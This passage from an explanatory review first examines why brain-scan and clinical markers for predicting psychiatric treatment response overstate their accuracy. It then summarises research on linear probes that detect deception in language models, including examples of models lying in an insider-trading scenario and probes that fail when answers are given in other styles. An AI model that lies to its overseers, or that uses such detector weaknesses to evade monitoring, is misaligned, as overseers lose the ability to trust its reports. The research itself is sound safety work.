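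The accuracy of machine-learning models has the same problem. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 49 teams tried to tell depressed people from healthy ones using structural brain scans. The teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues trained a standard classifier on scans from 934 depressed and 934 healthy people and got 61% accuracy. They then repeated the whole procedure on thousands of small random samples of the same people, treating each sample as a separate study.

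Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% with samples of 20, and from 35% to 81% with samples of 100. It varied by a similar amount for a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans.

They also varied the training and test sets separately. When they tested every model on the same 300 people, models trained on only 20 people never scored above 69%. When they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on groups of 20, its accuracy ran from 35% to 95%. Small test sets were therefore the main source of the spectacular results. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n people is:

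√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true accuracy of 61%, that is about 11 percentage points with 20 test patients and 5 points with 100.

This scatter goes in both directions, so it becomes an overestimate only when results are published selectively. Flint and colleagues classified diagnoses rather than predicting treatment response, but the same formula applies to both tasks.

Cohen and colleagues left open whether accuracy in MRI studies of treatment response falls in larger samples because the patients are more varied. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew all their samples from one pool, so chance alone can produce it. Differences between patients may also contribute, since real small studies often recruit patients who are unusually alike.

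Research on psychosis followed a similar course. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* plots the accuracy of diagnostic studies by year. Until 2015, most reported between 70% and 100%. From 2016, results ranged from chance to 85%. Among studies of first-episode psychosis, those with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.59, excluding one outlier).

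### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the held-out patients gets into a model before cross-validation tests it on them. For example, a researcher might pick the best measurements using all the patients' data, including the held-out patients'.

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured how much difference leakage makes. They used resting fMRI connectivity from four large data sets to predict people's age, reasoning test scores and attention problems, first without leakage and then with one kind of leakage at a time. These are the correlations between predicted and actual values in one of the data sets, which had about 400 to 600 people.

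| Predicted | No leakage | Connections chosen using everyone | 20% of people duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The inflation was greatest where the true predictive signal was weakest. Brain connectivity did not usefully predict attention problems, yet choosing the connections from the full data set, including the data used for testing, produced a correlation of 0.48, which would count as a strong result for a treatment marker. Entering two scans of one person as if they came from two people has the same effect as duplicating data, so duplication is a more plausible error than it sounds.

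Other leaks did little to inflate the results. Putting members of one family in both the training and test sets raised correlations by at most 0.02 in the full data sets and 0.04 among twins. Removing the effects of other variables from the whole data set before splitting it made predictions worse, and Rosenblatt and colleagues found that the correlation for reasoning fell by 0.09. Leaky feature selection inflated results least in the largest data set, which had nearly 8,000 people. Treatment studies are usually hundreds of times smaller, so it may inflate their results more.

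It is hard to say how many published results leakage has affected, because papers often describe their methods too briefly. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies, ten of which may have leaked information by reducing the number of features before splitting the data. In the Dutch re-analysis of the depression biotypes, a near-perfect correlation disappeared under proper cross-validation.

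### Five schizophrenia trials

Even a cross-validation without leaks tests a model on patients from the study that produced it. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) could also test models on patients from other studies. They obtained patient records from five international trials that randomised people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic drug or placebo. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers, respectively. All five used the same symptom scale, and 1,513 patients had scores after four weeks.

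Chekroud and colleagues built one model per trial to predict remission at week 4. Each model could use 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and treatment, but no brain recordings. They used elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.50 no matter how common remission is.

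| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained it | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

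The models initially scored 22 points above chance. That margin fell to 10 points under cross-validation and to 4 when the models were tested on another trial. Overfitting within a trial therefore caused more of the drop than the change of trial, but the change still removed most of the margin that remained after cross-validation.

Pooling four trials made no difference on average, even though it gave the model more patients, and more varied ones, to learn from. Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern with three other definitions of improvement and with a second type of model.

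The researchers suggest three explanations. Patients diagnosed with schizophrenia may differ too much from one another. The trials may not have collected the information that matters. Or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial recruited and treated people. If the last explanation is right, prediction would be even harder in ordinary clinics, which differ more from one another than these five trials did, because one company sponsored all five and ran them in similar ways.

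Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, instead blame the number of predictors, 217. When too many predictors are useless, much of what a model fits is noise. They took 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used, and kept only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient took the drug or placebo. They pooled the patients from all the trials before splitting them into training and test sets, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result.

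Hieronymus and colleagues trained an elastic net on 33 predictors, using samples about as large as Chekroud's, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to bring the total back to 217, balanced accuracy fell to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had reported. A combination of five models, using only the 33 real predictors, reached 0.60 with 384 training patients, 0.63 with 4,384, and 0.68 on three further trials not used to build it.

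This is good evidence that the 2024 result was too pessimistic. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that differences between trials are harmless. They also chose the 33 predictors partly because these had done well in earlier and preliminary analyses, which may have slightly favoured the smaller models. Some of the accuracy may be trivial, because a patient who starts just above the cut-off for remission needs less improvement to reach it. They call their results far from clinically useful.

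Their simulations suggest why adding more measurements has rarely helped. With 400 patients and 10 fairly strong predictors among 90 useless ones, an elastic net reached 79% to 100% of the best possible performance. With 50 very weak predictors among 450 useless ones, it reached only 41%, even with 1,600 patients. If any routinely collected measurement had a strong, simple relationship with outcome, researchers would probably have found it by now.

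### Markers that change between scans

A marker also has to give roughly the same reading when nothing relevant about the patient has changed. Researchers express this reliability as a number from 0, when a second reading bears no relation to the first, to 1, when everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. Unreliable measurement weakens any correlation in a predictable way:

observed r = true r × √(marker reliability × outcome reliability)

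Suppose a brain process has a correlation of 0.5 with true improvement, the scan measuring it has a reliability of 0.4, and the depression rating has a reliability of 0.8. Measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. The scan would then explain only 8% of the variation in the ratings, even though the process accounts for 25% of the variation in true improvement.

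Unreliable measurement shrinks correlations, so it can't explain strong first results on its own. Small samples can inflate them. A study of 40 patients needs an observed correlation of at least 0.31 to reach statistical significance. Even this fairly strong marker would reach that threshold less than half the time, and whenever it did, the study would overstate the correlation that a large study using the same measurements would find.

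A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for task fMRI. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments in which about 1,000 people in total repeated a task in the scanner. The average reliability was 0.397 in the 77 experiments where researchers reported every value they had calculated. It was 0.705 in the other 13, where they reported only values above some minimum, so selective reporting had inflated even the estimates of how reliable the measurements were.

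Many of those scans were old, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two recent data sets from modern scanners, with 45 and 20 people who were scanned again after a few months. Across 11 common tasks, reliability in each task's target brain region ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

Each task produced strong activity in the expected brain region when Elliott and colleagues averaged across people. But psychologists had designed most of the tasks to produce the same response in everybody, which leaves little stable difference between people. Most task measures, including EMBARC's measure of conflict regulation, also subtract activity in one condition from activity in another, and the difference between two noisy numbers is less reliable than either number.

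The formula gives a rough check on published results. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, even a perfect marker's correlation with the ratings could not exceed 0.57. EMBARC's emotional-conflict model reached a correlation of 0.49 for patients on sertraline, which would imply a true correlation of 0.87. Either the model measured something much more reliable than a typical task measure, or 0.49 is an overestimate.

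Low reliability raises the number of patients a study needs. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 people if both measurements are perfect. Elliott and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 214 if the scan has a reliability of 0.397, even with a perfect measure of the outcome. They give the median sample size of fMRI studies as 28.5 people.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) object in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* that reliability depends on what researchers measure. The commentary's preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, cites eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images. These studies combined signals from many parts of the brain, whereas older measures averaged over one region, and they reached reliabilities above 0.75 over short intervals. Elliott and colleagues had also suggested combining signals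 and had warned against applying one reliability figure to every task. But high reliability is easier to reach over short intervals, and a marker for choosing an antidepressant has to stay stable at least until the patient starts the drug.

Resting scans are not clearly better. *The YOUth cohort study* cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the average reliability of a single connection was 0.29, and the search for depression biotypes started with thousands of such connections. Longer scans give more consistent measurements, and *Striving toward translation* (Elliott, Knodt and Hariri, 2021) lists collecting more data from each person among the ways to improve fMRI. But many patients would find an hour in the scanner hard to tolerate.

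Better reliability alone would not solve the problem. Measures of brain anatomy, such as cortical thickness, had reliabilities of around 0.9 in the data that Elliott and colleagues analysed. The 49 competition teams had structural scans, but none distinguished depressed people from healthy ones with more than 65% accuracy.

### What survived in larger studies?

Small effects have survived, but mostly in diagnosis or in forecasts that don't need a brain scan. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* notes that establishing reliable brain-wide associations takes thousands of people. It also describes a blind competition to detect autism from brain scans, where the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80 on hidden data and 0.72 on data from a site added later. Some published studies that combined scans with questionnaires had reported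 accuracies of 95% to 100%. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* reports that structural scans from more than 3,400 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave accuracies of only 50% to 60%.

Predictions from clinical information have held up somewhat better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports models of antipsychotic response built in two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. When tested on the other group, each group's models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%. Versions with eight or nine variables did about as well. Like Hieronymus and colleagues' work, this suggests that a short list of predictors can carry over to new patients.

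A related task is to predict which people with early warning signs will develop psychosis. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* (2025) tested a model on a second group of patients and found that it beat chance but was less accurate than it was originally. The paper cites an earlier model whose accuracy dropped from 85% to 73%.

The most robust result came from estimating how severe people's depression was, which is easier than forecasting what a treatment will do. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (2025), a model did this with five inputs, including everyday functioning and neuroticism. Its estimates correlated with the actual severity scores at 0.60 on average across nine outside samples, and at 0.48 in the worst of them.

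A balanced accuracy of 0.65 is a real but limited improvement over chance, which is 0.5. About 35% of the schizophrenia patients in the 18 trials reached remission. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65, a patient predicted to remit has a 50% chance of remitting, compared with 22% for a patient predicted not to. Much of this difference probably reflects which patients would have remitted even on placebo, since remission was only about five percentage points more common on the drugs (36.4%) than on placebo (31.1%).

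Among brain markers of antidepressant response, the ATR index has come closest to the same level. In the later trial of 180 patients, it predicted remission with 74.3% sensitivity and 55.3% specificity, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. But unlike the schizophrenia models, it can be used only after the patient has taken the drug for a week.

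## How much was there to predict?

Small samples, overfitting and noisy measurements can all hide a marker that works. But markers for choosing a drug may also have failed because patients differ little in how much an antidepressant helps them beyond placebo. If sertraline adds about two points for nearly everyone, then b3 in the first section's equation is close to zero for every possible marker, however precisely it is measured. Plöderl and Hengartner (2019), in *What are the chances for personalised treatment with antidepressants*, called variation in benefit a largely unexplored prerequisite of personalised treatment.

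### The outcome nobody sees

*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) uses a simulated trial to illustrate the problem. Patients start with an average HAM-D score of 25 and finish with an average of 12.5 on sertraline or 14.5 on placebo. Final scores have a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups.

Suppose a patient's symptom score falls from 25 to 10 on sertraline. On placebo she might have finished at 12, which would mean the drug lowered her score by two points. She might also have finished at 22, which would make the drug's effect 12 points, or at 7, which would mean the drug left her worse off. The trial can't show which, because she can't take both treatments over the same eight weeks. The placebo group shows only how patients like her do on average without the drug. Calling her a "responder" implies that the drug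 caused her recovery, but she might have been classed as one on placebo too.

### The variance argument

A trial can still give indirect evidence about how much the benefit varies. Let P be a patient's improvement on placebo and E the extra improvement from the drug, so that improvement on the drug is P + E. The spread of improvement in the drug group is then:

SD(drug)² = SD(placebo)² + SD(effect)² + 2ρ × SD(placebo) × SD(effect)

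SD is the standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between P and E. If the drug's effect has nothing to do with how a patient would do on placebo, ρ is zero and the last term disappears:

SD(effect) = √(SD(drug)² − SD(placebo)²)

With standard deviations of 8.0 points on the drug and 7.8 on placebo, the standard deviation of the drug's effect across patients is √(64.0 − 60.8), or about 1.8 points. If the effects follow a bell curve with an average of two points, about two-thirds of patients gain between 0.2 and 3.8 points, and only about 3 in 1,000 gain more than seven.

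If so, a marker could improve treatment very little. Suppose two drugs each add two points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across patients, and a patient's benefit from one is unrelated to their benefit from the other. A test that always picked the better drug for each patient would raise the average benefit from two points to about three.

### Drug and placebo groups vary by the same amount

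Several teams have compared the two spreads using a public data set of 522 antidepressant trials. They divide the standard deviation in the drug group by the one in the placebo group, so a ratio above 1 suggests the drug helps some patients more than others. In *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) analysed 169 placebo-controlled trials with 58,687 patients. Their main model gave a ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02). Munkholm and colleagues used 222 trials with 61,144 patients and got 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. The ratio did not differ significantly between drugs.

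These results are precise, but they come from overlapping sets of trials, so they don't confirm one another independently. The ratio of 8.0 to 7.8 in the example above is 1.03, which is already slightly above the upper limit of Volkmann's interval.

One team using the same data set did conclude that the benefit varies. It divided each group's standard deviation by that group's average improvement before comparing the groups. This makes sense if the spread of scores grows in proportion to the average, but Volkmann and colleagues found that in their data a 10% larger average improvement went with a spread only about 1% larger.

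Munkholm and colleagues describe a similar result in schizophrenia from an earlier analysis by their group, which found surprisingly weak evidence that antipsychotics help some patients more than others.

### How equal spreads could hide real differences

The calculation assumes that ρ is zero, but it could well be negative, because a patient who would recover on placebo has few symptoms left for a drug to remove. The drug would then help most the patients who would do worst on placebo. That would narrow the spread of outcomes, and could cancel out the widening caused by differences in the drug's effect.

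Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much variation in benefit could be hidden in this way if the true ratio were 1.02, the top of their interval. The last two columns assume that benefits follow a bell curve with an average of two points, and the final column is calculated from their figures.

| Correlation between placebo improvement and drug effect | Largest possible spread of the effect (HAM-D points) | Patients gaining more than 7 points | Patients doing worse on the drug than on placebo |
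|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 8.9% | 29% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22.1% | 38% |
| −1.0 | 15.5 | 37.3% | 45% |

So the trials are compatible with a drug that has almost the same effect on everyone, and also with one that helps a fifth of patients a great deal and leaves more than a third worse off. Volkmann and colleagues think large differences are unlikely, because they require a strong negative correlation between P and E. Munkholm and colleagues add that the spreads are exactly equal only if the covariance of P and E is minus half the variance of E. It would be an odd coincidence if 19 different antidepressants all came close to meeting that condition, although the drugs may be similar enough to share the pattern.

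We can use the same equation to check EMBARC's SELSER signature, whose predictions correlated with improvement at 0.60 on sertraline and at about zero on placebo. A marker unrelated to P can predict improvement on the drug only through E, so its correlation cannot exceed SD(effect) divided by SD(drug). If SD(effect) is 1.8 points, the correlation can be at most 0.22. A true correlation of 0.60 would require an SD(effect) of at least 4.8 points. If improvement varied equally in the two groups, ρ would then have to be −0.3 or lower.

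### Patient-level evidence from schizophrenia

Published trial averages aren't enough to estimate ρ. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate it for antipsychotics in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*. They found one suitable trial, in which stable patients came off their medication and were randomly assigned to six weeks of an antipsychotic (384 people) or placebo (88 people). Patients could then take the antipsychotic paliperidone in an open-label phase, so the trial had results on both placebo and an antipsychotic for those who switched from placebo.

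McCutcheon and colleagues estimated ρ in three ways.

| Method | Estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Change during the placebo period against change during the later drug period | −0.62 |
| Drug effect predicted from age, sex and starting severity | −0.32 |
| Average placebo improvement against average drug effect across 66 trials | −0.39 |

They used the weakest of these to calculate that the effect varies by 13.5 points around an average of 8.6 on the PANSS, the standard symptom scale for schizophrenia. A quarter of patients would gain at least 17.7 points, and a quarter would be at least half a point worse off than on placebo, many of them by several points. *Understanding variability*, an overview of this kind of meta-analysis, marks a reversal, because McCutcheon had earlier studied the same 17,202 trial patients and found less variation on antipsychotics than on placebo.

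If ρ were also −0.32 for antidepressants, their effect could vary by about five points, which is just enough for SELSER's result to be possible. But all three methods can produce a negative correlation even when the drug has the same effect on everyone. In the first method, the score at the changeover ends the placebo period and begins the drug period, so a patient who is having a bad week at that point will seem to have done badly on placebo and then well on the drug. If the scores at the start, changeover and end were purely random fluctuation around a fixed level, the correlation would be about −0.5. Patients could also switch early because placebo was not working, so some switched when they were at their worst.

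The comparison across trials has a similar flaw. A trial's drug effect is the drug group's improvement minus the placebo group's, so a placebo group that does well by chance makes the drug look weaker. Volkmann and colleagues also warn that a correlation across trials may be absent or even reversed across patients. The second method is less affected by these problems, but it still estimates the drug effect partly from the same 88 placebo patients, and it captures only the part of the effect that depends on age, sex and severity.

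There is also a difficulty with the formula McCutcheon and colleagues used to turn ρ into a spread:

SD(effect) = SD(placebo) × (√(ratio² − 1 + ρ²) − ρ)

When the drug group varies less than the placebo group, the underlying equation has two positive solutions, and this formula gives the larger. With a ratio of 0.97 and a ρ of −0.32, the spread of the effect could be 53% or 11% of the placebo spread. McCutcheon and colleagues have shown that equal variances don't rule out large differences between patients, but their estimate of 13.5 points is much less secure.

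### Giving the same patient the drug twice

A better test would give each patient the drug and placebo more than once. In an ordinary crossover trial, a patient takes one and then the other, which gives a single estimate of that patient's benefit, and much of that estimate may be random fluctuation. In a repeated crossover, each patient repeats both treatments, so researchers can check whether the patients who benefited most the first time also did so the second time.

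Suppose random fluctuation adds an error of four points to each score. The first and second estimates would then correlate at about 0.09 if the true benefit varies by 1.8 points, and at about 0.44 if it varies by five points. A trial of about 40 patients would have a good chance of detecting the larger correlation, so it could help to tell the two possibilities apart.

Depression is a poor fit for this design. Munkholm and colleagues note that symptoms fluctuate, that antidepressants may take weeks to work, and that the effects of taking or stopping a drug can carry over into the next period. A patient might also recover during the first period, leaving nothing to treat in the second. The alternative is to find a moderator and confirm it in a new placebo-controlled trial, since a marker that reliably separates patients who benefit from those who don't would prove that both groups exist.

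### A total made of unlike symptoms

Patients could also benefit in different ways that the total score does not show. The HAM-D adds up ratings of low mood, guilt, sleep, appetite, agitation, libido and other symptoms. As Rajpurkar and colleagues note, two people with the same total can have very different conditions. If a drug takes two points off one patient's insomnia and two off another's guilt, both totals fall by the same amount. An SSRI can also lift a patient's mood while lowering libido, and the two changes partly cancel out in the total.

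Munkholm and colleagues raise the same problem with the scale and accept that the variance ratio might differ for other outcomes. A marker might therefore predict how a drug affects sleep or loss of pleasure, even if the benefit in total points is nearly the same for every patient.

The iSPOT-D data give this idea little support so far, since knowing which drug a patient took did not significantly improve Rajpurkar and colleagues' forecast for any symptom. A symptom's starting score often accounted for about half of the forecast or more, from 45% for loss of interest to 64% for waking too early. But Rajpurkar and colleagues had no placebo group, so they could not test whether a symptom improved because of the drug.

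### Most of the improvement happens on placebo

In Munkholm's example, patients improve by 12.5 points on sertraline and 10.5 on placebo, so 84% of the average improvement occurs without the drug. The drug's effect accounts for even less of the variation between patients. The standard deviations are 8.0 on sertraline and 7.8 on placebo. If the drug's effect is uncorrelated with improvement on placebo, differences in placebo improvement account for 95% of the variance in the drug group, leaving 5% for differences in the drug's effect.

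A researcher who searches the drug group for predictors of improvement is therefore much more likely to find a prognostic marker than a moderator, as happened with rACC theta in EMBARC. Even a marker that perfectly predicted the drug's effect would correlate with improvement at only 0.22, and a study of 40 patients would usually miss it. A mediocre predictor of who would improve without the drug could easily correlate more strongly.

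Prognostic results are also easy to mistake for successful treatment selection. Technology Networks' *Biomarkers May Guide Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* attributes the higher response rate in SMART-D to marker-guided treatment selection, but the higher rate reflected a difference between groups of patients.

### Choosing a drug from symptoms and history

Patients' symptoms and history have mostly been no better than brain markers for choosing between drugs, which suggests that unreliable scans and EEG are not the only reason the markers fail. *Personalized Antidepressant Selection and Pathway to Novel Treatments* reviews trials that compared an SSRI alone with combinations of antidepressants. Severity, insomnia, becoming depressed before age 18 and an episode lasting more than two years did not predict who would do better on which treatment. Melancholic, anxious and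 atypical forms of depression did not predict a better response to one antidepressant over another either. We would expect these results if the drugs' relative effects varied little between patients, but most trials are too small to detect a modest moderator of any kind.

The most successful attempt so far is PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that ranks antidepressants for each patient. Its developers used patient-level data from 130 randomised trials with more than 40,000 participants, and the health records of over 25 million primary care patients in England, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. Patients list the side effects they most want to avoid. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains that several prediction models contribute to the ranking, which the doctor and patient discuss before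 choosing a drug. The tool needs no scan or blood test and takes three minutes.

A 2026 trial in *JAMA* randomised 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to usual care or to antidepressant treatment personalised with a prediction tool called PETRUSHKA. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% of those in usual care. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored 1.9 points lower on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.1). The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls the trial the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective.

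The trial's main outcome was whether patients stopped treatment, and the result for it is fairly strong. That result could have arisen even if every antidepressant would have relieved a given patient's depression equally well. More than half of the difference between the groups came from patients who stopped because of side effects (9% with the tool and 16% without). Antidepressants have different side effects, and patients mind some more than others, so someone who is worried about gaining weight can avoid the drugs most likely to cause it.

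The improvement in symptoms is harder to interpret. It was about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the average advantage of an antidepressant over placebo, which is surprisingly large for a choice among antidepressants. Better adherence can't easily explain it, because if an extra 10% of patients stay on a drug that improves symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, the group's average improves by only 0.03. Only 129 patients in each group had a depression score at 24 weeks, less than half of those randomised. Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, and those who helped to choose their drug may have expected more from it or felt better cared for.

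Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told HCPLive that the bottom line is "we can personalize treatment". The trial supports this claim for side effects. To show that the tool also predicts which drug will relieve a patient's depression, researchers would need to give the control group the same conversation about side effects and a ranking that leaves out the individual predictions of benefit.

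## Do readings of an AI model's internal state predict its behaviour?

Researchers who train probes on AI models often report an AUC of 0.95 or more, while 0.8 would be a good result for a marker of antidepressant response. But most of these probes detect something the model is already doing, such as writing a lie, which is easier than forecasting what it will do later. Studies of forecasting have found a real signal, but its advantage over a monitor that reads only the text is usually small or untested.

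### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available models, has 62 layers, and each list contains 5,376 numbers.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built a typical deception probe for this model and three smaller ones. The procedure has four steps:

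1. Collect labelled examples. Kumar had each model answer 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to answer falsely.
2. Record the activations at one layer. Kumar used the last token of each answer. Call this list of numbers h.
3. Fit the weights. Logistic regression finds a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b that together best separate the honest answers from the deceptive ones. Kumar used 60% of the examples for this.
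4. Score new answers with the formula below.

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, and the function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.5. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which σ turns into a score of about 0.62. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe would label this answer deceptive.

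A probe for Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 weights but only 1,200 training examples, so it can overfit just as a brain-scan model can. Kumar limited this by penalising large weights. Trying every layer and reporting the best one is another way to overfit. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to intervene, avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

### Detection, forecasting and transfer

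A probe's score can support three claims. Detection means the score reflects what the model is doing now. Forecasting means a score taken now predicts what the same model will do later. Transfer means the probe still works in settings unlike its training data, or on a new version of the model. A developer who wants to stop an AI agent before it causes harm needs forecasting, and almost always transfer too, because real use differs from the test set.

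For each claim, the natural comparison is a monitor that reads only the text, often another language model. Outperforming that monitor is the equivalent of showing incremental validity in psychiatry.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) sets out a careful way to compare a probe of a model's activations with text-based predictors. Both get the same cases, and the text stops at exactly the character where the researchers recorded the activations. The probe counts as better only if it beats two text-based predictors. Even then, another text-based method might get more information from the same text.

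### Detecting deception

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the probes on simple contrasts between honest and deceptive responses, then tested them in more realistic settings. In one of these settings, described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit it or lie.

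*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probes separated honest from deceptive responses on Llama-3.3-70B with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. But they also gave high scores to some text that was only about deception. The deception in the tests was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning, so a text monitor could have caught it too. The result is therefore good evidence that the probes can detect deception, but not that detecting it required access to the model's activations.

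Smith and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Llama probes, raise a more basic problem. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that the field lacks trustworthy examples of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and they give three reasons.

Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, it may respond only to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

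In other cases, the model may be playing a part. One scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty test, gives the model the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also wrote stage directions about its posture and tone of voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Its denial may not have been deceptive, just as an actor who speaks false lines is not deceiving the audience.

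A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. If the prompt really changed what Gemini believed, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie.

Deception probes have much the same problem as the dexamethasone test, which researchers judged against disputed diagnoses of melancholia. A probe can reach an AUC of 0.99 by learning whatever the labels track, even if that isn't deception. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as labelling an answer deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, and think they are useful but insufficient. Labels based on written reasoning, for example, miss deception when the model doesn't write down its intention, which is when a probe would be most valuable.

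In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored these answers almost the same as the successful lies. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUC was 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the false ones. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that a model has been instructed to deceive, whether or not it then says anything false.

That could be useful, but anyone who can read the prompt can see the instruction. Kumar compared the probes with a text classifier based on word frequencies, which had an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.56. This is a very weak baseline, so beating it is little evidence of how the probes would compare with a language model that reads the whole exchange.

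### Why probes fail in new settings

Kumar's probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on answers similar to their training data. When Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare, the average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had learned.

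Kumar tested four accounts of how models might encode deception, to find out why the probes were so fragile.

| Account | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the activations | Use only one dimension of the activations | AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, which Kumar takes as a rejection |
| Several dimensions | Use five dimensions | AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, but no dimension stood out from chance |
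| A cone of related directions | Look for asymmetry between a direction and its opposite | Inconclusive |
| Probes really measure the model's uncertainty | Remove uncertainty from the activations | AUC fell by at most 0.004, so rejected |

The one-dimension test is weaker than it looks because it used the direction in which activations vary most, which may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's linear probe also scored each answer along a single direction, and it reached an AUC of at least 0.998.

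The transfer tests are better evidence against a single, universal direction for deception. With the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, meaning it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive about 85% of the time.

Kumar found more support for another explanation, that the training data were too narrow. In the largest model, new probes trained on the plain answers and four of the styles reached an average AUC of 0.983 on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of the training data.

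But the new probes also used a different layer, and much of the recovery came with that change. On the four held-out styles, the average AUC was 0.485 at the original layer and 0.921 at the new layer with plain training data. Adding the varied styles raised it to 0.983. Kumar had re-selected the layer while training on the varied data, so that data may also have helped identify the better layer. A developer who had happened to pick the original layer could not have predicted the failure on other styles from the near-perfect scores on plain answers.

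### Choosing which directions to use

Two related studies tried to improve transfer by restricting which directions a probe can use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, answer questions in 16 roles, including a spin doctor, a whistleblower and a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each role and found the three directions in which the roles differed most. A probe then used three numbers per answer instead of thousands.

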